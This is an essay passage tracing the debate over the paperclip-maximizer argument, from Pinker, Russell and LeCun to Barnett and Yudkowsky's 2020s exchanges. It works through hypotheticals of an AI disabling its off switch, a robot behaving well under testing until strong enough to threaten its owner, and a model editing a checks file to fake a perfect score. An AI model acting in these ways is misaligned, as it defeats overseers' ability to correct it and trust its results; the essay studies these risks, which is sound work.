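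Pinker stood by what he had said about Russell. He acknowledged that Russell worried about badly designed machines, but wrote that Russell had also listed five reasons for optimism, and that these showed the fears were misconceived to begin with. He accused Russell of a "two-step" common among people who spread fear of AI, in which they imagine an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then announce that it must have safeguards. Russell himself replied later that year.

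Pinker then wrote that if people built a system to make paperclips without taking into account that they didn't want to become paperclips, "it might wreak havoc". He argued that this was exactly why "no one would ever implement" a machine with that single goal. He said no complex technology pursues one goal at the expense of everything else, and that even his Cuisinart, a food processor, has a safety guard. He ended by joking that such an AI would be artificial but "not in the least bit I" (intelligent).

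Pinker's concession about havoc changes his argument. In the book, he found the story absurd partly because a machine clever enough to do such damage would be too clever to blunder into it. In the letter, he allows that the machine might do the damage if someone built it. He has dropped the claim that such a machine is incoherent, or at least no longer needs it, and his objection now depends entirely on the claim that no one would build it. His joke about the letters A and I still denies that the machine is intelligent, but this is now only a point about words, because he accepts that the same machine might wreak havoc, which Loosemore had spent years arguing it couldn't do.

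Pinker had mentioned food processors in 2015 as products of ordinary common sense. The Cuisinart is a good example, because it has a guard and everyone knows what a spinning blade does to a finger. It also shows why a superintelligence would be harder to guard. The blade cannot plan a way around the guard, and the designer only had to consider how the machine would be used in a kitchen. Engineers who wanted to guard a superintelligence would first have to know which of its possible actions would cause harm.

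### How much can one trust the builders?

Pinker's case depends on how builders behave, and he offered some evidence about that in an essay for a volume on AI that came out the same year. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* repeats the passage from the book almost word for word. The people are now "idiotic" instead of "moronic", and the skill of weighing goals is now something engineers might forget to install "and test". Pinker then adds an argument from history.

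In the early twentieth century, he writes, Western societies tolerated shocking numbers of deaths in factories, homes and vehicles. As people came to value life more, governments and engineers used accident statistics to design safer machines and write stricter rules. Accidental death rates in these settings have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peak, and often by 99 per cent. He argues that people who warn about AI write as if none of this had happened and engineers might suddenly give an untested machine control of the physical world.

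This is a much better argument than insulting the machine, because it gives a mechanism. The figures are also impressive, since a fall of 95 per cent means one death where there used to be twenty.

But this mechanism depends on accidents. Engineers learned where to put guards partly by counting the injured, and the high death rates Pinker starts from show how people treated new machines before they had counted enough. His history supports the objection that no one would build a paperclip maximizer if AI first fails in small ways that resemble the large ones, so that people can learn from them. It is much less reassuring about a machine whose first serious failure leaves people no chance to correct it. Pinker would say that no such machine is coming, because AI improves step by step like other technology, so the disagreement is again about how fast AI will improve.

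Bundy describes a case that neither side seems to have used. In 1983 Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, in which satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch and destroy the missiles with lasers. The system would have had only seconds to act, so no human could have approved its decisions. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that it would probably mistake something harmless for an attack and start the nuclear war it was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a rising moon and a flock of geese for missiles, but people had been there to overrule them. Scientists from the British Ministry of Defence who were working on the project admitted to Bundy's group that they agreed.

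The programme became saner, so Pinker could cite the episode in his favour. According to Bundy, who was one of the experts, the experts objected and a free society listened. But a president had proposed to give a machine of very limited intelligence the power to start shooting on its own, and scientists who thought this a mistake were working on the programme, so "no one would ever" is too strong. The episode better supports the more modest and less reassuring claim that sensible people usually win the argument in time.

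Bundy also mentions the "flash crash" of 2010, which he blames on a financial system run by fast, secret automated agents that competed with one another. In that case, firms really had put machines in charge. None of them wanted a crash, and each presumably had a good commercial reason for using its own agents.

### Where the popular version came from

Pinker tells his readers that he isn't making up the drips, the jars and the smileys, and all three do have earlier sources. Marcus wrote about the dopamine drip in 2012, the jars come from Muehlhauser's FAQ for MIRI, and the smileys come from Yudkowsky. Loosemore attacked all three together, as examples of one mistake, in an essay published through IEET in 2014. Pinker also attacks them together, and he draws the same contrast between a brilliant machine and an imbecilic one that Hibbard drew in 2006.

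It is unclear whether Pinker got the argument from Loosemore. The adaptation in Popular Science names Naam and Russell but not Loosemore or Hibbard, though the omission proves little because the magazine printed it without notes. In his 2019 essay, Pinker traced the worry about literal-minded machines back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in the middle of the twentieth century compared a learning machine to a "djinnee" that would be under no obligation to decide as we would. Pinker quotes Wiener saying that such a machine decides on the basis of what it has learned, but then discusses, as before, goals that people give to machines.

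Pinker had at least two chances to come across the older examples. In November 2014 Edge published *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and invited comments. Its introduction names Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as part of the conversation, and Pinker, Shermer and Russell are all listed as commentators. A few months later Pinker and Yudkowsky answered the same Edge question, and anyone who browsed the answers could have read about the smileys.

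There is also evidence that Pinker's case had a separate origin. He used the alpha-male argument in a comment on Edge in 2014, before any of the borrowed examples appeared beside it. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), an extract from a magazine article, quotes an early wording in which he already calls goals extraneous to intelligence. The food-processor example appeared in 2015, again without the drips or jars. So his argument about builders seems to have grown out of his own views about technology and progress, and he later applied it to stories other people had collected. His argument about the imbecilic machine could have come from Hibbard and Loosemore, but it could equally be what most people say on first hearing the story, as the Salon journalist did to Bostrom in 2014.

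The other popular writers show little sign of having followed the older exchange. Shermer quotes Pinker. Bundy's list of ten works includes nothing by Loosemore or Hibbard. It does include a paper by Davis and Marcus, but that paper is about common-sense reasoning. Cegłowski at least knew the orthogonality thesis by name.

Pinker had probably heard the reply before his book came out. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström sat on a panel with him in Brussels in October 2017. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, Häggström (2019) recalls explaining Omohundro and Bostrom's distinction between final and instrumental goals, then hearing Pinker make a mistake minutes later that the explanation had ruled out. This is Häggström's side of the story, and he was angry when he wrote it. The book appeared early in 2018, so it may have been too late to change much after the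 panel. But Pinker repeated the passage in 2019, replacing "moronic" with "idiotic" and keeping the sentence about goals being extraneous to intelligence a few paragraphs above it.

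## Researchers and replies, 2019 to 2020

In 2019 some prominent AI researchers made much the same case as Pinker, who studies the human mind and doesn't build AI systems. Stuart Russell, whom Pinker had listed among those who weren't worried, replied to them and to Pinker in his book *Human Compatible*, and in 2020 he argued with Pinker directly.

### Elephants, orangutans and coffee

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published *Don’t Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American in September 2019. The essay mostly repeats Pinker's alpha-male argument, with more examples from zoology. Female Asian elephants cooperate without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates, so the drive to dominate seems to have more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI never went through natural selection, so it never needed an instinct for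 survival. LeCun and Zador concluded that its intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

That view is close to the orthogonality thesis, and like Pinker, they found it comforting. They treated goals as something people install. The essay contains none of the four versions of the objection, but LeCun soon made one of them on Facebook, where Russell and others publicly challenged him.

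Russell described an imaginary world in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth one point and the human has a one per cent chance of stopping the robot, the robot's expected reward is 0.99 points if it ignores the button and 1 point if it presses it. The robot therefore presses the button, even though nobody has given it hatred or a fear of death.

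Zador replied that killing people is risky because other people may retaliate. If they have a five per cent chance of stopping the robot afterwards, pressing the button is worth only 0.95, so the robot doesn't press it. He added that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, since it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid. Zador is right about retaliation, but the threat of it protects people only while they are strong. Once the risk falls to half a per cent, pressing the button is worth 0.995, and the robot presses it.

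LeCun thought the example belonged to a fantasy world in which people were clever enough to design a superintelligence but "ridiculously stupid" about its objectives. He compared it to warning that cars without brakes would kill people. Designers would include safeguards in the objective and a way to add more when they noticed bad behaviour. If that failed, they could build a second machine solely to stop the first, and he expected the second to win because it was specialised. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) quotes him as saying that, until someone had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, they were all "arguing about the sex of angels".

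This is the "no one would build it" version of the objection, from someone well placed to know what builders are like. But LeCun expected designers to write only part of an autonomous machine's objective. Another part would be trainable, so that the machine's handlers could teach it to behave without rewriting the code. The designers couldn't find out what goal that part had learned by rereading their code.

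### Goals that come with common sense

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, rejected an assumption that LeCun and Russell largely shared, that people would give the machine its goals. Her New York Times opinion piece, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, discussed Russell's example of a climate-control system that tries to restore carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell thought nobody would be able to "insert" an objective into a machine with general intelligence. In her view, its objectives would develop along with the rest of its mind as it lived among people, and common sense, values and social judgment would temper how it pursued them.

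Mitchell also doubted that such a machine would keep the speed and precision of a computer. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". People's neurons perform elaborate calculations all day, but people can't use them to add up a grocery bill. Mitchell suspected that many supposed defects of human thought, including emotions and some biases, are part of what makes people generally intelligent.

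Her argument is a form of the stupidity version. Pinker mainly applied the label "artificially stupid", but she predicts that no one could build a machine with general intelligence and without social judgment. If she is right, the paperclip maximizer can't exist.

Mitchell says she can't prove her view. Humans, the only generally intelligent creatures we know, do pick up common sense by growing up in society, which is some evidence for it. But some of them become swindlers, who have plenty of social judgment and use it to work out which lies people will believe. So Mitchell gives a good reason to expect a machine's goals to develop alongside its understanding, but a weaker one to expect those goals to be decent.

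Ernest Davis, who published *Rebooting AI* with Gary Marcus in 2019, had been less trusting in 2014, when he wanted programmers to tell a machine to follow the standards of admirable people who had died. His machine would learn common sense, but people would deliberately install at least one rule.

### Russell's replies

Russell criticised what he called the "standard model" of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. He had helped to teach this method, having co-written the most widely used textbook on AI. His article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), based on a chapter of *Human Compatible*, goes through the objections he had heard from colleagues.

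Perhaps the most common objection was that people could always switch the machine off. Russell replied, much as Bostrom had, that a superintelligence would have taken precautions, because it can't finish its task once it is off. He wrote that stopping it would be no easier than beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares". The comparison slightly understates people's advantage, because Go players start even, while people control the building and can cut the power before the machine acts. Russell's argument is stronger once the machine is in wide use. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, on *Human Compatible*, points out that Russell imagines thousands of AIs driving cars and running much else, and that keeping them all in boxes would be like trying to keep electricity in a box.

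The roboticist Rodney Brooks had made a different objection, that a program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people had set would also understand the problems it was causing them. Russell agreed that the machine might well understand. But if its best plan causes those problems, people must have left something they value out of the goal, so the machine has no reason to count the problems against the plan. Bensinger's essay had made the same "knows but doesn't care" argument six years earlier.

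Russell also answered Pinker's appeal to the safety culture of advanced societies. He wrote that this culture has produced Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that when it works, it consists of people pointing out how something could fail and then preventing it. By this reasoning, anyone who promises to add safeguards concedes that there is a problem to solve. LeCun's brakes are a fair example, since people fit them to cars that would be dangerous without them.

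The concession is real but small, because LeCun and Pinker could accept that a superintelligence needs safeguards and still expect competent engineers to add them routinely, just as aircraft designers routinely make wings that stay on. Russell therefore also had to show that the safeguards would be hard to design. He thought they would be, because people can't state completely what they want.

Russell proposed that designers stop trying to specify a machine's objective in full. Its goal would be to satisfy people's preferences, but it would start out uncertain what they were and treat orders, thanks and complaints as evidence about them. Bensinger's critic had wanted something similar in 2013.

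Suppose a household robot finds some old metal in the garage. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its owner would like the metal made into paperclips, which would be worth 10 points to her. There is a 20 per cent chance that the metal is a motorbike she is restoring, in which case the loss would be 100 points. If the robot disables its off switch and goes ahead, it can expect

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

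If it picks up its tools where she can see it and lets her switch it off should she object, it can expect

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

so it leaves the switch alone. The coffee robot wanted to disable the human for the sake of a single percentage point, while this one gains from her interference.

The result depends on the owner noticing in time and on the robot remaining unsure. If it becomes certain that she wants the paperclips, it can expect 10 points either way and has no reason to protect the switch. The robot may also be certain and wrong, as in an example of Russell's that Slate Star Codex retells. A robot concludes that a person values a paperclip at 80 cents, when she values it at that only at weekends and at 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot never considered that possibility, no amount of evidence will convince it, but if it considers every possibility, it can't generalise from anything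 she does. According to the review, Russell acknowledged that no working example of a solution existed.

### Pinker's answers

Russell and Pinker met for a podcast in June 2020, and the Future of Life Institute published the transcript as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). Pinker said he at first took the paperclip story for a spoof, and that human bodies are a pretty poor source of iron. He repeated that the story requires both the designers and the machine to be idiotic.

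He gave two examples against the idea that an intelligent system must protect itself. An iPhone doesn't resist when its owner drops it in the toilet, and a bee dies when it stings someone in defence of the colony. The iPhone example proves little because an iPhone doesn't make plans. The bee example fits Russell's account well, since the bee gives up its life when that serves the colony. A paperclip maximizer would also accept its own destruction if that led to more paperclips, but it rarely would.

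Pinker's main complaint was that the frightening stories all involve a machine with a single goal, when even a car has brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Russell called this a red herring. Any list of goals, however long, amounts to a way of ranking possible futures, and the machine will look for the future that ranks highest. People will leave things off the list because they never think to mention them. Nobody's list of human values includes the colour of the sky, he said, yet many people would be very upset if someone turned it orange with pink stripes. If an orange sky made any listed goal even slightly easier to achieve, the machine would have a reason to turn the sky orange and no reason to stop.

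This is a good answer to the point about single goals. A longer list prevents only the failures its writers thought of, as the engineer's penalty did in the paperclip factory. But not every omission would necessarily be catastrophic. An orange sky would be horrible, but people could live under it.

Pinker agreed that a "super-optimizer" with one goal would be a menace, but said it would be "self-evidently unintelligent". Russell suggested they stop using the word "intelligent", because Pinker seemed to use it to mean that a machine behaves as we would wish. He asked Pinker to write down the objective he would give a superintelligence, so that Bostrom and others could look for ways it might go wrong.

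Pinker conceded that he might have overestimated the common sense of AI researchers, but he thought nobody needed a warning against building a machine with unlimited power and the sole aim of making people happy. He argued that engineers could build tools for particular problems that don't need to rank every possible future. This is probably his best answer, since someone who wants paperclips can buy a machine that bends wire. It also makes his case depend on what people will choose to build. Russell's replies show why a powerful machine with an incomplete goal would be dangerous, but Pinker had already granted this in his 2019 letter.

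### Which reply meets which objection

Much of the argument repeats itself because people use a good reply against the wrong version of the objection. The most frequent example is "knows but doesn't care", which works against Jiro, who inferred from the machine's knowledge that people could easily make it obey. It doesn't work against LeCun's objection, because how a machine would rank its options has no bearing on whether engineers would build and release it.

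The reply answers the charge of stupidity only if "intelligent" means good at reaching goals. Someone who thinks intelligence includes having sensible goals can agree that the machine knows what we meant and doesn't care, and call it stupid for that reason.

| Reply | Where it works | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The machine knows but doesn't care | The inference version, because a machine can predict what people meant without ranking its plans by it. Also the incoherence version, if the machine's goal was never the one its designers described | The never-built version, which is about people. Also the stupidity version, if "intelligent" includes having sensible ends |
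| The machine would resist anyone trying to switch it off | The part of the never-built version that relies on correcting the machine after its release | The part that says nobody would build it |
| Safeguards concede the problem | The suggestion that nobody needs to study the danger because engineers will deal with it | The claim that engineers will in fact deal with it |
| A list of goals always leaves something out | The never-built version, where it relies on engineers adding more goals | The claim that people will build limited tools instead |
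| Competition makes people careless | The never-built version, because careful people may not be the ones who decide | The stupidity version, and any doubt about whether such a machine is possible |
| Nobody need choose the bad goal | The never-built version, where it asks who would choose paperclips | The claim that tests would expose the goal |
| A weak machine passes tests that a stronger one would fail | The never-built version, where it relies on testing | The claim that AI will become powerful slowly, through many small failures |

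Mitchell's prediction doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. To answer her, someone would have to show that a machine can acquire general intelligence without acquiring decent values. That is a question about how minds develop, and the replies in the table mostly start from the premise that a machine can.

### Why someone might build it anyway

Pinker's phrase was "no one would ever", which is a claim about every developer. Torres had counted at least 45 projects to build a general AI. If each had a 99 per cent chance of being careful, and their chances were independent, the chance that all 45 were careful would be

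0.99⁴⁵ ≈ 0.64

leaving a 36 per cent chance that at least one was not. The careless project might also be one of the less capable ones, so this isn't the chance of a disaster. But it shows how much more Pinker needs than a high opinion of the average engineer.

Competition could make carelessness more common. In the Facebook debate, Richard Mallah said that people would have strong incentives to make money from AI before they had made it safe enough. Bengio, who like LeCun pioneered the neural networks behind much recent AI, worried that someone greedy for power might release a dangerous system even if others knew how to prevent the accident. Neither argument depends on the builders being stupid. For example, a manager who believes a rival will launch first may decide to skip planned tests.

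Russell thought Facebook had already done what LeCun said no one would do, by choosing what to show people so as to maximise clicks. In their written exchange, LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped doing this years before, and Russell replied that it had stopped because clicks were the wrong objective. When Russell told the story to Pinker in 2020, he attributed that explanation to LeCun. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, since the company had noticed bad effects and changed the objective.

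Both sides were partly right. Competent people did give a system with billions of users an objective they later abandoned, so "no one would" is false for systems of that kind. But they were able to replace the objective, which might not be possible with a superintelligence. The harm is harder to measure. Russell wrote of disastrous consequences for democracy, while Slate Star Codex cited studies finding that social media didn't increase support for right-wing populism and that YouTube's recommendations didn't tend to radicalise people, though earlier versions may have been worse.

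Russell's other example was the fossil fuel industry, which he compared to a machine pursuing profit while the rest of humanity fails to stop it. Pinker's simpler explanation was that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. This is more convincing, but it doesn't help his case. If people will keep using something harmful because it is convenient and the damage falls on others, they might do the same with a profitable AI.

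In some of these stories, the builders don't choose the bad goal. Facebook's engineers chose clicks, and according to Russell, the system then learned to get them by manipulating people's preferences, which nobody had asked for. As with the smiley faces, asking who would be foolish enough to want that is no use. The builders would have to find out what the system had learned, and the obvious way to do that is to test it.

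### A test that a weak machine passes

Pinker told Russell that people should "test the living daylights out of" any system before giving it control of anything. Russell doubted that tests could provide much confidence, and gave the example of Intel's Pentium chip. Intel had run billions of test calculations on the chip and still missed a fault that made it get some divisions wrong (Russell remembered the fault as one in multiplication). Testing a superintelligence would be harder than testing division, where anyone can check the answer, because testers would have to foresee what it might do with the whole world.

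The Pentium is a useful warning about rare faults, but more tests might have found its fault, because the chip divided the same way in the laboratory as on a customer's desk. A machine whose best plan depends on its own strength is a harder problem. Slate Star Codex describes a robot whose reward is hearing its owner say "thank you". A weak robot can do no better than finish its chores, but a stronger one might get its thanks much faster by holding the owner at gunpoint.

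Suppose the robot can earn 100 thank-yous this year by doing its chores. If it threatens the owner and succeeds, it gets 1,000. If it fails, he switches it off and it gets none. The threat is worth 1,000 multiplied by its chance of success, so the robot will do its chores as long as that chance is below ten per cent. At one per cent, for example, the threat is worth only 10 thank-yous. The owner can test the robot every day for a year, and it will take out the rubbish perfectly, just as a robot that cared about him would. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the fault doesn't affect the robot's behaviour until the robot is strong enough.

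This robot passes without deceiving anyone. A cleverer one might also realise that people are testing it and behave well on purpose, which would be worse, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

The argument is much older than *Human Compatible*. Yudkowsky had applied it to the smiley machine by 2008, and in 2013 the commenter who described the reward button under Bensinger's essay generalized it. He was alarmed at how many flawed designs would seem to work while the machine was less capable than people. As the machine approached human ability, every correction would give it another reason to hide its goal, and once it surpassed people, it could kill them.

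Another participant in that discussion thought training would fix the problem long before then. If a machine asked to knit a sweater made a tiny one to save yarn, people would tell it off. A machine that was going to misinterpret "make humans happy" would have misinterpreted thousands of simpler requests first, and its makers would have scrapped it. The reply was that the machine might only have learned to avoid whatever made people type "Bad AI!", which it would do by asking what they meant while it was weak, but could do by stopping them from typing once it was strong.

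One participant argued that if trainers rewarded a machine whenever it used its robotic arm to write a prime number on a blackboard, it might come to value primes on the blackboard and have no interest in the reward. If it later found out how to press its own reward button, it would see that doing so puts no primes on the board, so it wouldn't press it. Similarly, people who have grown fond of someone don't usually want a drug that would make them stop caring, however pleasant the drug was. On this view, training on sweaters and houses could leave a machine with a lasting desire to do what people want.

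That is possible, and it would be very good news. But the machine that values primes and the machine that values the reward both write primes while the trainers control the button, so the trainers can't tell which one they have from the blackboard alone.

### What the critics can still say

Some of the critics' best arguments came from Russell. He told Pinker that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, because people would probably get early warnings. If they couldn't work out how to prevent the danger, they would put strong restrictions on further development. The thank-you robot shows how such a warning could come about. It does its chores if a threat has less than a ten per cent chance of success, and threatens its owner if the chance is higher. A robot that puts the chance at 15 per cent will therefore threaten him and usually fail. The owner,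 and everyone else who had bought one, would then learn exactly what was wrong. The testing argument is most worrying if machines pass quickly from being too weak to try to being too strong to stop, and neither Russell nor Yudkowsky could show from the argument alone that they would.

The Pentium error is a similar example. Russell said it was part of the reason chip designers had become less hostile to formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. Pinker thinks safety improves this way, with engineers learning from failures that people survive.

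Pinker also used Russell's point about testing against him. If the world is too complicated for testers to foresee what a machine will do, he argued, it is too complicated for the machine to foresee how people will respond. It would have to learn by experiment, at the pace the physical world allows, and would make stupid mistakes along the way. This is a serious objection to any story in which every step of the machine's plan works the first time. The testers still have a somewhat harder task, because they have to rule out every dangerous plan, while the machine needs only one that works. But if its plan fails, people may take precautions that make another attempt harder.

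LeCun could add that people needn't get the objective right at the start if they can keep changing it. By the end of the Facebook debate, he thought he and Russell probably agreed that nobody can predict all the effects of an objective, and that people must therefore be able to update it. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building something very powerful whose objective people could no longer change. Russell's robot, which was uncertain about its objective, was meant to keep that risk low by having a reason to accept the change.

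## What trained language models did to the assumptions, 2020 to 2026

Russell and LeCun argued about how people should set a machine's objective and how easily they could change it later. In October 2016 Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, had asked whether people would write the objective at all.

### Programmed or learned desires

In Slate Star Codex's *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?*, Alexander warned that he knew nothing about the subject, then described two ways to view the neural networks that had recently become good at recognising faces and speech. An engineer would see such a network as one tool among many. A paperclip maximizer might use it to recognise paperclips, but its desire to make them would come from another part, probably one more like ordinary programming. A biologist would point out that the brain uses similar cells for seeing,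 thinking and wanting, and that the human frontal lobe probably evolved from regions that handled the senses in fish. On this view, a network that can see may need only modest changes before it can want things, and its wants would be muddled, as people's are.

On the biologist's view, a machine might learn morality as a child learns the word "bird". Her mother points at a sparrow and a raven and corrects her about a bat, and soon the child can recognize birds without a definition. Alexander knew the standard objection, that the machine might learn that happiness is good and then inject everyone with heroin. He replied that people don't draw this conclusion from their own moral lessons, though he admitted he wasn't sure why. One of his readers objected that teachers have some false moral beliefs, so the machine would learn something other than goodness, just as a child would learn the wrong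 meaning of "bird" if told that bats are birds and penguins aren't.

Alexander also hoped that a machine built this way might want paperclips the way people want sex, strongly but not to the exclusion of everything else. Another reader replied that someone, perhaps a dim middle manager at a paperclip factory, could still train a machine to treat paperclips as the moral foundation of the universe.

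Large language models turned out to be closer to the biologist's picture. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Engineers write the program that assigns the rewards, but nobody writes down what the model's goals should be. Whatever serves as its goals is spread through the same billions of numbers as its knowledge, which resembles the distributed design Loosemore preferred.

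### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He granted that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand people, and had always expected trouble making it care. But he thought they had also predicted trouble with a step in between, specifying a function that rates how good or bad any outcome is about as reliably as a person would.

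In 2016 Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he discussed the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called the scene "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and explained that the broom's objective had left out other things Mickey cared about.

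GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Barnett argued that anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and read the answer, so people would soon have an adequate function for judging outcomes that they could put into a machine. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values. A year later he restated the argument more simply, writing that many people around 2015 had expected a general AI to follow a badly specified goal to its literal extreme, and that language models mostly didn't behave like that.

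Bensinger had replied to Jiro that programmers must set the goal before the machine understands people. GPT-4 understood people fairly well while its developers could still retrain it or switch it off, so they could use that understanding to shape what came next. This is stronger support for the objection that a machine would infer what we meant than anything Jiro said in 2013. Barnett suspected that MIRI had expected machines to master language only just before they became too powerful to correct. He quoted Bensinger's admission that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted such skill with language so early.

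Pinker deserves some credit here too, because he had expected a system skilled in language to interpret requests sensibly, and GPT-4 generally did.

A model with an "adequate" function can be a decent adviser but a poor target for a powerful machine to optimize. Suppose the model wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. Someone who asks it about a single harmful plan will almost certainly get a sensible answer. But a machine that searches a million harmful plans for the one with the highest score will find about a thousand that the model approves, and will pick from those. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand much better than human judgement, which seems fair for an adviser.

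### What MIRI's researchers answered

Yudkowsky replied in the discussion under Barnett's post that at no time since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting something into the machine's preferences, and he compared the help good predictions gave with this to the help smooth ball bearings would give someone building a perpetual motion machine. Barnett objected that his post had said the same about superintelligence, and that Yudkowsky was responding to a stereotyped opponent instead of to him.

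Bensinger asked what practical use people could make of a machine's skill with language if superintelligence were, say, eight years away. One participant suggested making systems think in English so that people could read their reasoning. MIRI had tried something similar. Bensinger agreed that this opened up new research, but he didn't think it solved a major part of the problem. He thought the main difficulty was aiming a superintelligence at any particular goal.

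One participant pointed out that a very short program could also dial a random number and ask whoever answered what was good, and nobody thinks that would make a superintelligence safe. Another replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could be part of the machine and have access to all its information. The comparison is unfair to Barnett in that respect, but it does isolate the disagreement, because somebody still has to make the machine act on the advice, whether it comes from a stranger or a model.

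In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, the 2007 essay that was the source of the story about the mother in the burning building. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay as a claim that superintelligences would struggle to understand human values, and pointed out that its central example wasn't an AI.

The text supports him on this. The device in the story, an "Outcome Pump", contains a tiny time machine that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. It isn't sentient and doesn't take instructions in English, so it understands nothing and can't misunderstand its owner. The owner selects his mother from a photograph and asks for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her into the air. The device has a regret button, but a burning beam kills him before he can reach it.

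The essay doesn't refute Barnett, however, because he had not said that it predicted stupid superintelligences. It argues that a wish is safe only if it includes a whole human morality. Barnett claimed that people could now refer to something close to that morality in a few words, by telling a machine to consult a model. One reviewer of his post found it implausible that the essay was not a parable about AI. The reviewer seems right too, since a parable about AI need not be about what an AI understands.

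Another participant asked how Yudkowsky knew that GPT-4 only predicted what people wanted and didn't also want it. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI on the history, was willing to say that current models did care about our preferences. He worried about whether more powerful models would do so robustly, with no competing goals and under much heavier pressure to get results. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could make models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules, without relying on extra filters. Barnett and Yudkowsky's exchange would have benefited from more tests like that, because much of it was about what people had meant in 2007.

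### From badly written goals to goals nobody chose

The people giving the warning changed it as well. According to Barnett, Soares said in the 2017 talk that the serious question was how to ensure "that the objectives we've specified are correct". In that version, people install the goal, and the accident happens when they specify it incorrectly.

MIRI was already looking at trained systems by then. In a comment on Slate Star Codex in 2016, Bensinger wrote that MIRI was spending about half its time on an agenda that paid more attention to present-day machine learning. MIRI's technical agenda of 2017 compared a machine's designers to natural selection. People can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without deciding that contraceptives are abhorrent. The comparison fits a learned goal better than an installed one, since people evolved without any explicit statement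 of natural selection's purpose inside them.

After GPT-4, the emphasis moved further. In the discussion of Barnett's post, a reply defending MIRI's position called the success of deep learning a "huge update against alignment success" because the large neural networks it trains are so opaque. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warned mainly of goals that training produces without anyone choosing them.

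Yudkowsky's 2008 smiley-face example already involved a trained network, so this was not an excuse invented after the models behaved well. Still, the new warning needs different evidence. The complexity of human values is a good reason to expect mistakes from someone writing them out by hand, but showing that training produces the wrong goal requires knowing something about what training produces.

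### Two goals that agree in training

Alexander had illustrated the problem with a dog. Its owner says "Bark!", it barks, and she gives it a treat. The dog can't tell from one treat whether it was rewarded for barking when told to, barking whenever she speaks, barking at all, or standing next to her.

Suppose developers train a model on 10,000 programming tasks, using a program that runs its code and scores it by the share of checks it passes. Training might produce a model whose goal is to do what the user meant, or one whose goal is to get a high score. In all 10,000 tasks, the checks are sound and the model can't interfere with them, so only working code gets a high score, and either model would write working code.

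In a hypothetical new task, two models must write code, and both can edit the file that contains the checks. One model's goal is to do what was meant, and the other's is to get a high score. The best code either can write will pass 70 per cent of the checks, but a small change to the file will make it report 100 per cent. The first model hands in the code that scores 70 per cent, while the second changes the file.

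Anyone who thought at the start that the first goal was three times as likely as the second should still think so after the training, because both goals predicted every result equally well:

3 × (1 ÷ 1)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 3

Asking the model what the user meant won't help. Both models know that she didn't want them to change the file, and both may say so, since truthful answers to such questions probably scored well in training. The odds change only when someone sees what the model does with an open file. If a model with the first goal would change it one time in a hundred, perhaps by mistake, and a model with the second would do so nine times in ten, then a single changed file brings the odds down to

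3 × (0.01 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.03

or about 30 to 1 in favour of the second goal.

The developers can add editable files to the training and penalise any model that changes them. That would count heavily against a simple desire for a high score, but not against a desire to get one by any means the developers won't notice. They would then need tasks on which a model with that second desire behaves differently from a model with the goal they wanted.

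A participant in the thread on Barnett's post explained why a model that understands people better isn't necessarily more likely to learn the intended goal. Better knowledge of the world makes every goal easier to represent, including the unwanted ones, so the result depends on how easily training finds the intended goal compared with the others.

Even a model with the wrong goal might not be a paperclip maximizer. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects unaligned AIs to seek legal rights, get jobs and trade with people instead of overthrowing human institutions. That is plausible as long as trade gets them more than force would. It is less reassuring about a machine like Bostrom's, which is strong enough to take what it wants.

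### Models that cheat and can say so

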